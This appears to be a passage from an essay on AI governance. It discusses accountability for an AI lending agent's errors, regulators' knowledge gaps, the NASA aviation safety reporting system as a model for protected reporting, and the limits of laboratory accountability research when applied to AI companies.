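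A combination of the two is harder to cheat. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of banks that reward traders for profit within fixed limits on risk. A trader who makes a fortune by breaking the limits can lose her job. For the lending agent, the bank could fix the sampling method in advance, have internal audit choose the files, and judge the head of lending on both the errors and her response to them. Surprise tests would help, since a form cannot show whether a duty manager can switch the agent off.

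Regulators also usually know less than firms about the technology, which is one of Shavell's reasons for relying on liability. This is a strong objection to detailed technical rules, since a 2024 rule on how lending software should match names might have made no sense for the agents of 2026. It is a weaker objection to requiring a bank to name a responsible person, test its agent and keep the results, because a regulator can check whether the bank tested the agent without knowing the best way to match names.

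Even so, the regulator has to be able to recognise a poor test. If it accepts whatever the bank submits, the bank's most convenient test will become the standard. Placing evaluators inside companies, as Amodei proposes, could narrow the gap in knowledge, but the evaluators would depend on the companies for access and might later want to work for them.

### Fear of blame and protected reporting

Holding named people responsible can lead them to hide mistakes. A loan officer who admits that he approved forty memos without reading them may lose his job, so he has a reason to keep quiet, and the bank learns nothing about its workload. Ramakrishnan identified a similar problem for companies that fear lawsuits. Managers may also try to silence people who report problems. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of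 an anonymous letter.

In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction on approach to an airport near Washington, descended too early, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

In 1976 the American aviation regulator, the FAA, and the space agency NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It works as follows:

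1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker reports a mistake or a hazard to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in the industry.
2. NASA removes the details that could identify the person.
3. Its analysts look for patterns and send out warnings.
4. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it does not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided that they reported within ten days and meet certain other conditions.

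The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and people lose it if the FAA has found them in violation during the previous five years. It covers only the regulator's penalties, so an injured passenger can still claim compensation. Aviation workers have filed more than two million reports, which suggests that they trust the system. Nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period.

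The bank could copy the principle by letting the loan officer keep his job if he reports the unread memos to internal audit within ten days. The head of lending would then have to fix the workload, and she would have no protection if she received his report and did nothing. This would make people answer for how they respond to errors and give them less reason to hide those errors.

A system like aviation's, in which pilots report safety problems to NASA, would be harder to set up among AI companies. A pilot shares the danger with her passengers, but an engineer who releases a faulty model usually does not, so she has less personal reason to report. A company may also fear that its reports will reveal its methods to competitors. Under the AI Act, companies report serious incidents to authorities that have a role in enforcement, which NASA does not. An AI version would need a recipient that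 could not impose fines, and clear rules to stop companies from using a report to escape liability to people they have harmed.

### From the laboratory to an AI company

None of the experiments took place inside an AI company. Most used students or volunteers, who had little to lose, and several lasted a single session. Tetlock told Beck that there is a big gap between the laboratory and the world, where people often answer to several audiences at once and try to influence all of them. Wilkins notes in a thesis on how people work with automation that research on accountability has mostly concerned people dealing with other people.

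The research on professionals gives more reason for caution. When researchers imposed accountability on the pilots, it had no significant effect. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising staff in a simulated meeting, found effects that differed considerably from laboratory results. Accountability sometimes led the staff to emphasise information that would please the people they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate. An engineer at an AI company might do the same if she answers to an executive who has made clear that he wants to release the model.

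Conditions at such a company may often resemble those in which accountability does harm. By the time a safety team reviews a model, the company may have spent heavily on training it and promised customers a release date. Tetlock and colleagues' results suggest that the staff will then find reasons to go ahead. A review before training begins, by outsiders whose verdict the company cannot predict, would be closer to the conditions in which accountability helps. This is an inference from studies of students' opinions about capital punishment and tuition fees, and it needs a direct test.

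The loan case is easier to study, because a bank makes thousands of similar decisions. The bank could tell officers on a random half of its lending teams, before they open each batch of memos, that a reviewer may ask them to explain any approval. It could then insert a few memos that rely on another firm's records and count how many each half catches. Both halves would need to be given the same time for each file. The bank could repeat the test with twenty files a day instead of sixty to see whether officers catch more mistakes because they have to answer for them or because they have time to look.
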